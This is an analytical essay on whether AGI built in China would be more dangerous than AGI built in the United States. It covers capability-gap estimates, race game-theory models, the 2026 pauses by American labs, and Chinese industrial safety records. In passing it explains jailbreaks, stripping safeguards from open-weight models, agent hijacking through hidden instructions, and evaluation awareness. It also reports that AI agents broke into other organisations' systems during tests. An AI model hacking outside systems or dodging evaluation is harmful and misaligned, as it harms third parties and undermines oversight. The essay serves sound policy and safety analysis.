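# Would a Chinese-Developed AGI Be Less Safe Than an American One? How to Assess the Claim

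## What the claim says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. American and Chinese companies lead the attempts to build one, and both governments treat the technology as a source of national power. Some researchers, executives and officials believe an AGI built in China would be more likely to cause a catastrophe than one built in the United States. This view is fairly recent. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the policy debate of 2021 and 2022 began with fears about misuse of advanced AI in general and only later narrowed to fears about China. The United States then imposed sweeping export controls in October 2022.

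The strongest version of the argument makes four points. Chinese developers trail American ones and are short of advanced chips, so they have more reason to skip precautions that take time. China has capable safety researchers, but their work has had little effect on what the companies do before releasing a model. The companies often publish their models for anyone to download, and users can then remove the developer's protections. If something went wrong inside a Chinese project, censorship and state control of the press would make the outside world less likely to hear about it in time.

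Most of this case appears in *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic writes that growing concern about risk among Chinese researchers "has not translated into safety practices on par with labs in the US". Its argument about competitive pressure supports the claim less than one might expect, because it argues that a close race would push American companies, as well as Chinese ones, to release models too fast. Anthropic also competes with the companies it criticises and wants tighter chip controls against them, which is a reason to check its evidence but not to dismiss it. The US government has made a narrower complaint. In 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, announced that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged American ones in security as well as performance, and warned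 of possible risks to application developers, consumers and national security.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, answered Anthropic in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He is "not convinced that a large U.S. lead in AI necessarily produces safer outcomes", and he adds that tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants. He does not argue that Chinese developers are careful. A commentary in The Wire China goes further, arguing that China is not currently racing towards AGI and is taking meaningful steps on governance and safety. If that is right, the part of the argument that relies on Chinese haste is much weaker.

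### Three kinds of safety, and a different question

"Safety" covers at least three hazards here, and a country could do well on one and badly on another.

Misuse is harm that a person does with an AI system's help, such as a cyberattack. Developers guard against it with model-level and system-level safeguards. Model-level safeguards are refusals and other protective behaviour trained into the model. System-level safeguards are filters and monitors that a company runs around a model it hosts. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. A model has open weights if its developer publishes its parameters, which lets anyone download, run and alter it. Users can then run the model without the company's filters and remove its refusals.

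Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without a malicious user. The usual worry is that a system capable enough to resist correction will be poorly aligned, meaning that it doesn't reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A company could be very good at stopping people from using its models to build bombs and still not know how to prevent loss of control.

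Security here means protection against theft and sabotage. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without its system-level safeguards, and a saboteur with access to training might plant hidden behaviour. In agent hijacking, a related attack that already exists, the attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker. Comparing the countries on theft is difficult because models whose weights are openly released don't need to be stolen.

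Discussions of Chinese AI can easily shift to a separate question, which is whose interests an obedient AGI would serve. Anthropic makes this shift in its paper when it asks what would have happened if a Chinese company had been first to build a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together. In this scenario, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would have had first access and could have used the model to break into critical American infrastructure. An American reader has good reason to fear that, but the outcome would be the same even if the model were perfectly aligned with its owners, immune to jailbreaks and safe from thieves. The same fear can arise in China about American models. Chan and Castillo, reporting for the Associated Press in September 2026, describe an article in which Chen Yixin, the head of China's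 state security ministry, named Claude and OpenAI's GPT as tools that make it easier to find and weaponise vulnerabilities.

A political system can affect safety in the narrow sense if it determines whether bad news gets passed on, or whether a court or a newspaper can stop a reckless project. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore draws too sharp a line in arguing that authoritarian rule is an internal characteristic of a country and does not make it a threat to others. But an argument for such an effect has to be about errors and their correction, and evidence of repression does not establish it.

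The main online debate on the subject also shifts from safety to which country's AGI would be preferable. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a forum post by someone who is a citizen of neither country, assumes for the sake of argument that an AGI will serve the national interest of the power that builds it, and asks why anyone else should prefer the American one. Many of the replies stay with that question. Some cite Xinjiang and Hong Kong, while others expect a Chinese government to share the proceeds of AGI more evenly than an American one would. Three of the points raised are about safety itself: Chinese development would be less transparent, it would be subject to fewer checks and balances, and China has a much smaller community of people working on the risks of very advanced AI.

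One participant asked whether China has counterparts to the American and British government institutes for AI safety, eminent scientists who publicly warn of extinction, company safety plans as detailed as those of OpenAI or Anthropic, and employees who resign in protest. The same participant argued for asking whether a nation's companies seem likely to produce an aligned superintelligence before asking what its leaders would do with one. Another participant cited a May 2024 report by Concordia AI as evidence that Chinese discussion of AI safety exists and sometimes covers the risk of extinction, though it is far less prominent than the American discussion. A third thought the leading companies were "equally opaque" wherever they are. Much of the thread rests on impressions, but the questions about institutes, scientists, plans and resignations can be checked.

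### The comparison

Stated exactly, the claim is an inequality between two conditional probabilities:

P(catastrophe | a Chinese project reaches AGI first) > P(catastrophe | an American project reaches AGI first)

The claim is that AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe if it is developed in China than if it is developed in the United States. Catastrophe here means mass death or a permanent loss of human control, whether through misuse, developers losing control of the AI, or theft or sabotage. Both probabilities could be high. Someone who put them at 30% for a Chinese AGI and 25% for an American one would accept the claim, but would still attribute most of the risk to AGI itself rather than to which country develops it.

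American developers are ahead at present, so something would have to change for a Chinese project to build AGI first. The Americans might slow down, the chip controls might fail, or a Chinese company might find a better method. Each of these would alter the risk by itself, whichever country was ahead. A useful test of the claim therefore holds the date and the closeness of the race fixed, as far as possible, and changes only the developer and the country around it.

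The inequality also doesn't settle what to do. A participant in the forum debate observed that people rarely face a choice between AGI in America and AGI in China, and more often choose whether a Chinese AGI follows an American one by six to twelve months or by three to six. Even people who want such a lead seem unsure how much it is worth. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could risk slowing down, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

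### The developers and the gap between them

The main American developers of frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time) are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Among Chinese companies, Chan and Castillo single out Moonshot AI (the Kimi models), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). ByteDance, which owns the chatbot Doubao, is another large Chinese company in the field.

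Chinese developers commonly release open weights, while the leading American companies keep their best models closed. Moonshot, for instance, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. This practice may be fading, as Anthropic observes that Chinese companies now seem to keep their best models closed too. The difference in release practices matters because some claims about Chinese safety are really about open release, and would apply equally to an American company that published the same weights.

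The two groups also differ in capability. CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Its method borrows from the statistics of school examinations. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

CAISI fitted scores to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, which puts every model on one scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so the American model has well over ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only two months. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public, so its estimate is probably better.

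The gap between Chinese and American models varies by test, model and field. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but on a private software test that CAISI built, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, released in June 2026, roughly matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall, a lag of about six months. In cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of about four months. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in cyber tests but remained well short of the frontier. In a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed on average 17 steps of a 32-step simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

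Most other estimates are similar. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the gap at three to twelve months, according to the Chinese version in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a comparison by the research group Epoch AI that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggested that the overall gap might be growing to nine months as the United States tightened its rules on chip rental and American companies made their models harder to distil, which means training another model on their outputs. US agencies accuse Chinese developers of large-scale, unauthorised distillation, and Beijing rejects the charge.

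Comparisons of raw scores are much less stable. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate from early October that the best Chinese models trailed by 3%, on a benchmark where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. When the leading models all score highly, a small difference in points can correspond to a lag of many months. Three weeks later, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the best American model on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By the end of November, the same model was 18 points behind, at 47 against 65, after Artificial Analysis had changed its method and American companies had released stronger models.

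### Same date or same capability

Because of the lag, the choice of which models to compare matters a great deal. DeepSeek V4 Pro can be compared with GPT-5.5, which came out at about the same time, or with GPT-5, which has about the same ability. CAISI has made both kinds of comparison. It measured V4's capabilities against the leading American models, but to compare running costs it chose GPT-5.4 mini, whose score of 749 was close to V4's.

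Suppose a Chinese model has weaker safeguards than an American model from the same month. The Chinese developer may care less about safety, or it may be at an earlier stage, with a model that cannot yet do the dangerous things that made the American company build its protections. Comparing models of equal capability removes that ambiguity, because it shows what each developer did once it had a model that strong. But it introduces a different bias, because the developer that reaches that level later has had extra months to learn from published methods. The same-date comparison is the right one for deciding which models are riskier to have in circulation today. The claim about AGI is closer to the equal-capability comparison, since it assumes that both projects have reached AGI.

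### From rivalry to outcome

Between the country where a company sits and a catastrophe there are several steps, and different evidence bears on each.

| Step | What the claim needs | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and safety culture | Chinese developers feel more pressure to hurry, or are worse at finding, reporting and fixing hazards | Formal models of races, accident records, interviews, surveys |
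| Law | China requires less of developers, or enforces less | Statutes, rules, enforcement cases |
| Company practice | Chinese companies test less before release and commit themselves to less | Company publications, outside grades |
| Model safeguards | Chinese models give way more easily to jailbreaks and hijacking | Controlled tests |
| Model behaviour | Chinese models deceive, or act without permission, more often | Controlled tests, incident reports |
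| Outcome | The differences persist in an AGI and are large enough to matter | Inference from present systems only |

Safety culture means the shared habits and incentives that determine whether an organisation finds, reports and fixes hazards. In company practice, a dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could carry out severe harm or help someone do so, and a safety framework is a company's published rules for which risks it tests and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort tests of its behaviour because the model may behave better than it would in use.

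A difference at one step may not carry over to the next. Strict laws can make up for a company that rushes, and a company that publishes nothing may still test thoroughly. An assessor can also count the same fact several times. If a developer releases open weights without first testing for misuse, an assessor might record that decision as poor company practice, as weak safeguards and later as an incident, but these findings are not three independent reasons to believe the claim.

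## What models of an AI race predict

People who expect a Chinese project to be reckless usually reason that a developer afraid of losing will skip precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses this reasoning as a game-theoretic model. The model is about competing teams and doesn't mention countries, but it shows which facts about two rivals would make one less careful than the other.

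### Safety as the price of speed

Each team has a capability *c*, which it can't change, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference to the outcome.

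A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and regards a rival's safe, working AI as no better than a disaster if *e* is 1.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. Suppose the leader picks safety level *s*. The follower can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it: the chance that the leader's AI works, multiplied by the value of a rival's success. Or it can try to overtake by dropping precautions. It then has to make up the whole gap in capability, so its own safety level must be below *s* − Δ, and the most it can expect from winning is just under *s* − Δ. It accepts defeat if

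*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses

*s*\* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the top team and the same reason for it, which is that at this level the second team would gain too little from winning to justify the extra risk. Four cases illustrate the formula.

| Lead Δ | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
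|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

The directions of these results are more believable than the numbers, which are not forecasts. Nobody knows how to convert an eight-month lag into units of Δ, and real precautions don't come on a scale from 0 to 1. In the model, a bigger lead makes the leader safer, more enmity makes it less safe, and halving enmity does as much good as doubling the lead. If the two teams are exactly level, neither takes any precautions.

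The number of competitors also affects the risk. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The actual race has about ten serious companies, so treating it as America against China probably understates the pressure on each company.

The most surprising result is that more information about capabilities can make disaster more likely. In a race between two teams with full enmity and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if both teams know both capabilities. A leader has a reason to cut corners if it knows a rival is close behind, but a team has much less to gain from doing so if it doesn't know where it stands.

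### Where nationality could come in

The formula has no term for a country. If one company leads another by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 whether the leader is American or Chinese. Deriving the claim from this model requires showing that a Chinese leader would have a smaller lead, face more enmity, or have different information about its rivals.

A Chinese company that reached AGI first would probably have come from behind and have only a small lead over several American companies. The model predicts that a company with such a small lead would take few precautions, whether it was Chinese or American.

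Enmity could also differ between the countries. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation above uses only the follower's, because the leader's choice depends on how much safety the follower would give up to avoid losing. Suppose American developers regard a Chinese victory as no better than a disaster (*e* = 1), while Chinese developers mind an American victory half as much (*e* = 0.5). With a lead of 0.2, an American team would choose a safety level of 0.4 and a Chinese team only 0.2. The Chinese AGI would be more dangerous because American developers were more hostile to a Chinese victory.

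Those values are invented, but a difference of this kind isn't far-fetched. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They point out that in the United States, a congressional commission proposed in 2024 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

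One model of this type does include political systems. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) assume that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do, based on research suggesting that democracies take more care to limit casualties in war. Under that assumption, races that involve autocracies are riskier, partly because a democracy facing a reckless rival lowers its own safety level in response. This supports the claim only for readers who already accept the assumption about regimes. That assumption is also about governments, while private companies are building the leading AI models in both countries.

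### Luck and the frustrated follower

In the 2013 model the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. Write *k* for a team's score, *c* − *s*. The probability that team *i* beats team *j* is

P(*i* wins) = σ(*m*(*k*ᵢ − *k*ⱼ)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function that CAISI uses to score models, and *m* is what the authors call decisiveness. When *m* is low, the outcome is close to a coin toss. A team with a score 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 5 and 88% if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety level returns to min(1, Δ/*e*).

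More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because dropping a precaution raises a competitor's chance of winning by more. The paper's example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the remaining work would take. It spent heavily on the project and carried out the first test in 1945, although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If AGI research becomes more predictable as it nears its goal, companies in either country could likewise become less cautious.

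Luck also changes the result on information, so that public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer than secrecy does, except when decisiveness is high. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40. Regular public testing of Chinese models might prevent a mistake like that. It might also alarm American companies if the tests showed Chinese companies close behind. Without a value for *m*, we can't tell from the theory which effect would be stronger.

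Luck matters to the claim about China because it sometimes lets a follower win. In the limiting case with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the follower chooses 0.2, which keeps it just within reach of the leader. Without luck, the follower's lower standard never matters. With some luck, the follower occasionally builds the first AI, and takes fewer precautions than the leader would have. A project that wins from behind is therefore likely to be less safe than one that wins from in front. This applies equally to an American company that is behind, and it does not apply to a Chinese company that gets ahead through a better method. If it were specific to China, I think it would be the best support that race models give to the claim.

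*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, gives the follower more options by letting states wait until they have learned how to deploy a technology safely. A follower waits if it is only moderately hostile or too far behind to have much chance of winning. A very hostile follower that is close enough to win gambles on a version it doesn't yet understand. If that follower catches up, the shared risk falls because the follower no longer has to gamble.

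Chinese companies are roughly six to nine months behind, so they could well be the dangerous kind of follower. But the claim is about a Chinese project that has already caught up, and this model predicts more caution at that point. Proof that Chinese companies cut corners while behind would therefore be a poor guide to what they would do in the lead.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Many people who want the United States to stay well ahead give safety as a reason. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a comfortable lead would let American developers use some of it to get safety right at the critical moment. The formula partly supports his argument. With enmity at 1, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety level.

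A larger national lead doesn't necessarily let the leading company be safer, because the company may have a closer rival at home. Suppose the leading American company has an American rival 0.05 behind it, with an enmity of 0.25, and a Chinese rival 0.3 behind it, with an enmity of 1. The American rival would overtake if the leader's safety level went above 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. The Chinese rival would overtake only if it went above 0.3. Doubling the lead over China to 0.6 wouldn't let the leader raise its safety level above 0.2 without being overtaken by the American rival.

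American companies could therefore use a national lead to improve safety only if they slowed down together or their government made them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved toward this view. In 2024 he wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he called for independent evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Coordination on pace is harder, particularly where a company's promise to pause depends on what its rivals do.

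A large lead might also be unstable. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the racers' premise that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If China believed this and saw the United States pulling away, it would have reason to sabotage or attack the American project, or to steal its results. China would probably hold back only if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and leave no time to spare for safety. Moreover, an AI could produce such an advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which would leave developers very little time to work out how to control it.

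This argument depends on its premise being true. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) describes a Chinese strategy of staying a year or two behind while putting AI into factories, robots and drones faster than the United States. It adds that the Chinese mostly don't believe in superintelligence, though Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek is a notable exception. If so, a big American lead might not provoke an attack, but China would also not be racing towards superintelligence, and the United States would have less need to hurry.

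A follower might instead benefit from the leader's work. Astral Codex Ten notes that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen. To the extent that safety research spreads too, a Chinese company that builds AGI a year after an American one can draw on an extra year of safety methods. That would make a late Chinese AGI safer than an early one, but it helps less if the Chinese company comes first.

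A published safety technique protects nobody until a company devotes staff time and computing power to using it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns of risk compensation: if a technology becomes somewhat safer, rivals may deploy versions they would otherwise have left alone, which can cancel or even reverse the improvement. A related paper, *The IAEA Solution*, examines a deal in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Ordinary leaks give the follower knowledge without any such condition.

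### What precautions cost, and what chip controls change

The 2013 model assumes that complete safety costs one full unit of capability. Let it cost *q* units instead, so that a team's score is *c* − *qs*. To make up a gap of Δ, the follower must now lower its safety level by Δ/*q*, and the leader's choice becomes

*s*\* = min(1, Δ/(*qe*)).

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.2 if *q* is 1 and 0.4 if *q* is 0.5. If *q* is 0.2 or less, the leader is completely safe. When precautions slow development by a small enough amount, there is no race to the bottom, however hostile the countries are to each other.

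Testing looks cheap. Astral Codex Ten estimated the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. It allowed $25 million for similar testing at a large company, against a likely $25 billion to $75 billion for training a model of the GPT-6 generation. Testing would thus add about 0.1% to the cost. People who worked at AI companies suggested 1%, after including staff, complexity and delay. Adding 2% to the cost of training would cut a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8 times. These figures are all one writer's estimates, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor for testing to be expensive.

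The estimate covers finding and reporting a problem, but fixing one could take much longer. A bad result may mean retraining a model or holding it back for months, and nobody knows what it would take to make an AGI reliably aligned. Competition is more likely to affect what a company does after a bad result than whether it is able to look for one. If safety required only testing and reporting, competitive pressure would explain very little, and a company in either country that skipped its tests would be doing so because it didn't care about them or because nobody required them.

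This bears on the argument that American chip controls make Chinese AI less safe by leaving Chinese companies too little computing power for testing. Chinese companies do face a shortage. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Large-scale chip sales to China could bring the ratio down to about two.

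A fixed testing cost takes up a larger share of a smaller budget. Testing that costs $25 million adds 0.1% to the cost of a $25 billion training run and 1% to that of a $2.5 billion one. Even 1% is affordable, so a lack of chips is a weak excuse for a company that runs no tests for dangerous capabilities. The shortage may matter more for protections that use computing power every time someone uses the model, such as monitors that check each request, because a company that can barely serve its customers has a reason to cut back on them.

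Chip controls could also raise the American leader's safety level by increasing its lead, or lower it by increasing Chinese enmity. Suppose they increase the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raise enmity from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety level would then fall from 0.4 to 0.3. There is no good measure of how much the controls have raised enmity. Ding's objection that they undermine cooperation on safety is about this increase in enmity, which under the formula could outweigh the months gained.

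### From "less safe" to "go faster"

Suppose the claim is true, and a Chinese AGI really would be twice as dangerous as an American one. It still doesn't follow that the United States should speed up. Take a 70% chance that the United States gets there first, with a 10% risk of catastrophe from an American AGI and 20% from a Chinese one. The total risk is

0.70 × 10% + 0.30 × 20% = 13%.

Now let the United States race. Its chance of being first rises to 85%, but haste adds three percentage points to the risk on both sides:

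0.85 × 13% + 0.15 × 23% = 14.5%.

Racing has made catastrophe more likely, even though it made the safer country more likely to win. Racing reduces the total risk only if the risk it adds is smaller than the gain in the chance of winning multiplied by the difference between the two countries' risks. Here that product is 0.15 × 10, or 1.5 percentage points, which is less than the three points racing adds. Someone who put the Chinese risk at 50% would get a product of six points and could reasonably favour racing. If China responded by speeding up as well, so that the American chance of winning stayed at 70%, the total risk would be 16%.

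Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows how much of the case for racing is unrelated to safety. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. A government concerned with its own survival considers a Chinese success as bad as a loss of control, so it goes ahead because 10% is the lower risk.

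The answer changes if only catastrophes are counted. Even if a Chinese superintelligence carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, twice the American figure, holding back would lead to catastrophe in only 4% of cases (20% of the 20% in which China built one), compared with 10% for going ahead. The Chinese system would have to be at least 50% likely to end in catastrophe before safety alone justified building first. The fear of Chinese dominance drives the decision in the original example, and that is a serious concern but separate from safety.

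The same authors dispute that a race is inevitable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. They think superintelligence is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

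The prediction depends mostly on the payoffs. A government that was confident it could control superintelligence, and wanted the power it would bring, might value racing alone at 12, which would put it back in a prisoner's dilemma. Even in a trust dilemma, each country needs a way to verify that the other is holding back. Katzke and Futerman's case for cooperation depends on their belief that a project on this scale would be hard to hide.

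Talk of a race can reduce trust. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues that claims that China is racing for superintelligence go beyond the evidence and could create the race they describe. In the model's terms, a country that repeatedly hears that its rival will not hold back has less reason to expect restraint, and so more reason to race. The claim that Chinese AGI would be uniquely dangerous can have the same effect, whether or not it is true.

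### The pauses of 2026

Several American developers slowed down in 2026, which provides a partial check on these arguments. On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. Both companies acted after their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, according to the Associated Press, and Reuters relayed a report that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry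 as a whole did not need to slow down.

The pauses were limited. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Two weeks is about 6% of an eight-month lead.

Chinese companies kept releasing models during the same period. Xiaomi published its MiMo-V2.6 models in September after scaling up reinforcement learning, the type of training that OpenAI had paused in August, and Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro by late October. Both releases may have been planned long before the American pauses, so they don't show that either company sped up to exploit them. After a summit in September, the United States announced that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing confirmed the talks but called them a China-U.S. AI dialogue. It isn't clear that the pauses influenced these plans.

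The episode counts against the simplest version of the racing argument, in which no company can risk stopping while China is close behind. Companies did stop, and the lead did not visibly shrink between CAISI's estimate for Z.ai in July and Epoch AI's in late November, though the two used different methods. The pauses are consistent with the idea that a lead gives companies time for safety, but also with other explanations, including fear of lawsuits, regulators and further embarrassment.

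The pauses are much weaker evidence about the difference between the countries. All the companies known to have paused were American, but the leading companies were also American, and the models predict that leaders have more room for caution than followers. Nobody has yet seen how a Chinese developer behaves when it is ahead. A Chinese company that quietly delayed a model would also be hard to tell apart from one that never considered a delay.

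## Evidence on safety culture from accident records, interviews and surveys

No Chinese company has yet led the AI race, so people who expect one to be careless often point to how China has handled other dangerous technologies. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security made this argument in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023). They start with Chernobyl, the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War. It came from a badly designed reactor, operators' mistakes and an authoritarian government that mishandled the emergency, although people at the time worried mostly about nuclear weapons. They think the danger of an AI accident is greatest in China for similar reasons.

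### The argument from history

Drexel and Kelley describe a cycle that begins with the Chinese government's desire to overtake the United States, since challengers often take more risks than incumbents. When something goes wrong, officials hide it because they could lose their positions for reporting bad news to their superiors, and a small problem grows into a large one. Censorship then keeps the public from learning what happened, which they call "disaster amnesia". So nobody can press for reform, and business owners have little reason to be more careful next time.

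They illustrate the effects of haste with Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which about 30 million people starved, and a rocket that hit a Chinese town in 1996 during a rush to sell satellite launches. Their examples of suppressed bad news are the blood trade of the 1990s, which infected at least a million people with HIV while local officials hid the evidence, and the SARS outbreak of 2002, which the government covered up for about four months. Their examples of amnesia are toxic toothpaste in 2007, poisoned infant formula in 2008 and the collision of two high-speed trains near Wenzhou in 2011. They also mention He Jiankui, who secretly produced the first gene-edited babies.

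Some of these cases are much more relevant than others. The famine came from a policy that a dictator imposed on farmers more than sixty years ago, and He Jiankui worked in secret and later went to prison. SARS is probably the most relevant. After that outbreak, China spent $850 million on public health systems to prevent another cover-up, yet weeks still passed between the first recorded case of COVID-19 in December 2019 and the government's admission that the virus could spread between people. A government that twice delayed news of an outbreak might also delay news of an AI system that its developers could not control.

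A list of Chinese failures can't show that China is worse than the United States, because anyone could compile a similar list for the United States. A fair comparison needs the number of accidents in each country and the amount of activity that produced them. Drexel and Kelley accept that disasters could happen anywhere and that the United States, as the leader in AI, faces a high risk of costly failures. They also dismiss much of China's reform after accidents as a façade. If that is right, death rates in dangerous Chinese industries should have stayed high.

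### Coal mining

Coal mining is a good industry to check because it has killed so many people in China, and both China and the United States publish death counts. The Associated Press's *Here are some of China's major coal mining disasters this century* (2026) lists six explosions between 2000 and 2009 that each killed more than 100 miners. *Characteristics of coal resources in China and statistical analysis and preventive measures* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that deaths in Chinese coal mines fell about 95%, from 6,995 in 2002 to 375 in 2017.

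The usual measure is deaths per million tonnes of coal. The American rate follows from the death counts in MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, which the federal mine regulator publishes, and the output figures in the National Mining Association's *U.S. Coal Production Trends 1980-2024* (2025). The trade association counts in short tons of 0.907 tonnes, so the rate for 2021 is

11 deaths ÷ (577.4 × 0.907) = 0.021 per million tonnes.

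| Year | China | United States | Chinese rate as a multiple of the American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 5.07 | 0.041 | about 120 |
| 2017 | 0.106 | 0.021 | about 5 |
| 2021 | 0.044 | 0.021 | about 2 |

By 2021, the death rate in Chinese coal mining was below the American rate of 2010, which was 0.049, although records ending in 2001 would have made Chinese mining look hopelessly dangerous. Annual deaths in American coal mining fell by 94%, from 1,158 to 68, between 1947 and 1985. China achieved a similar fall in 15 years while mining far more coal. It could copy equipment and methods that other countries had spent decades developing, but it still had to adopt them.

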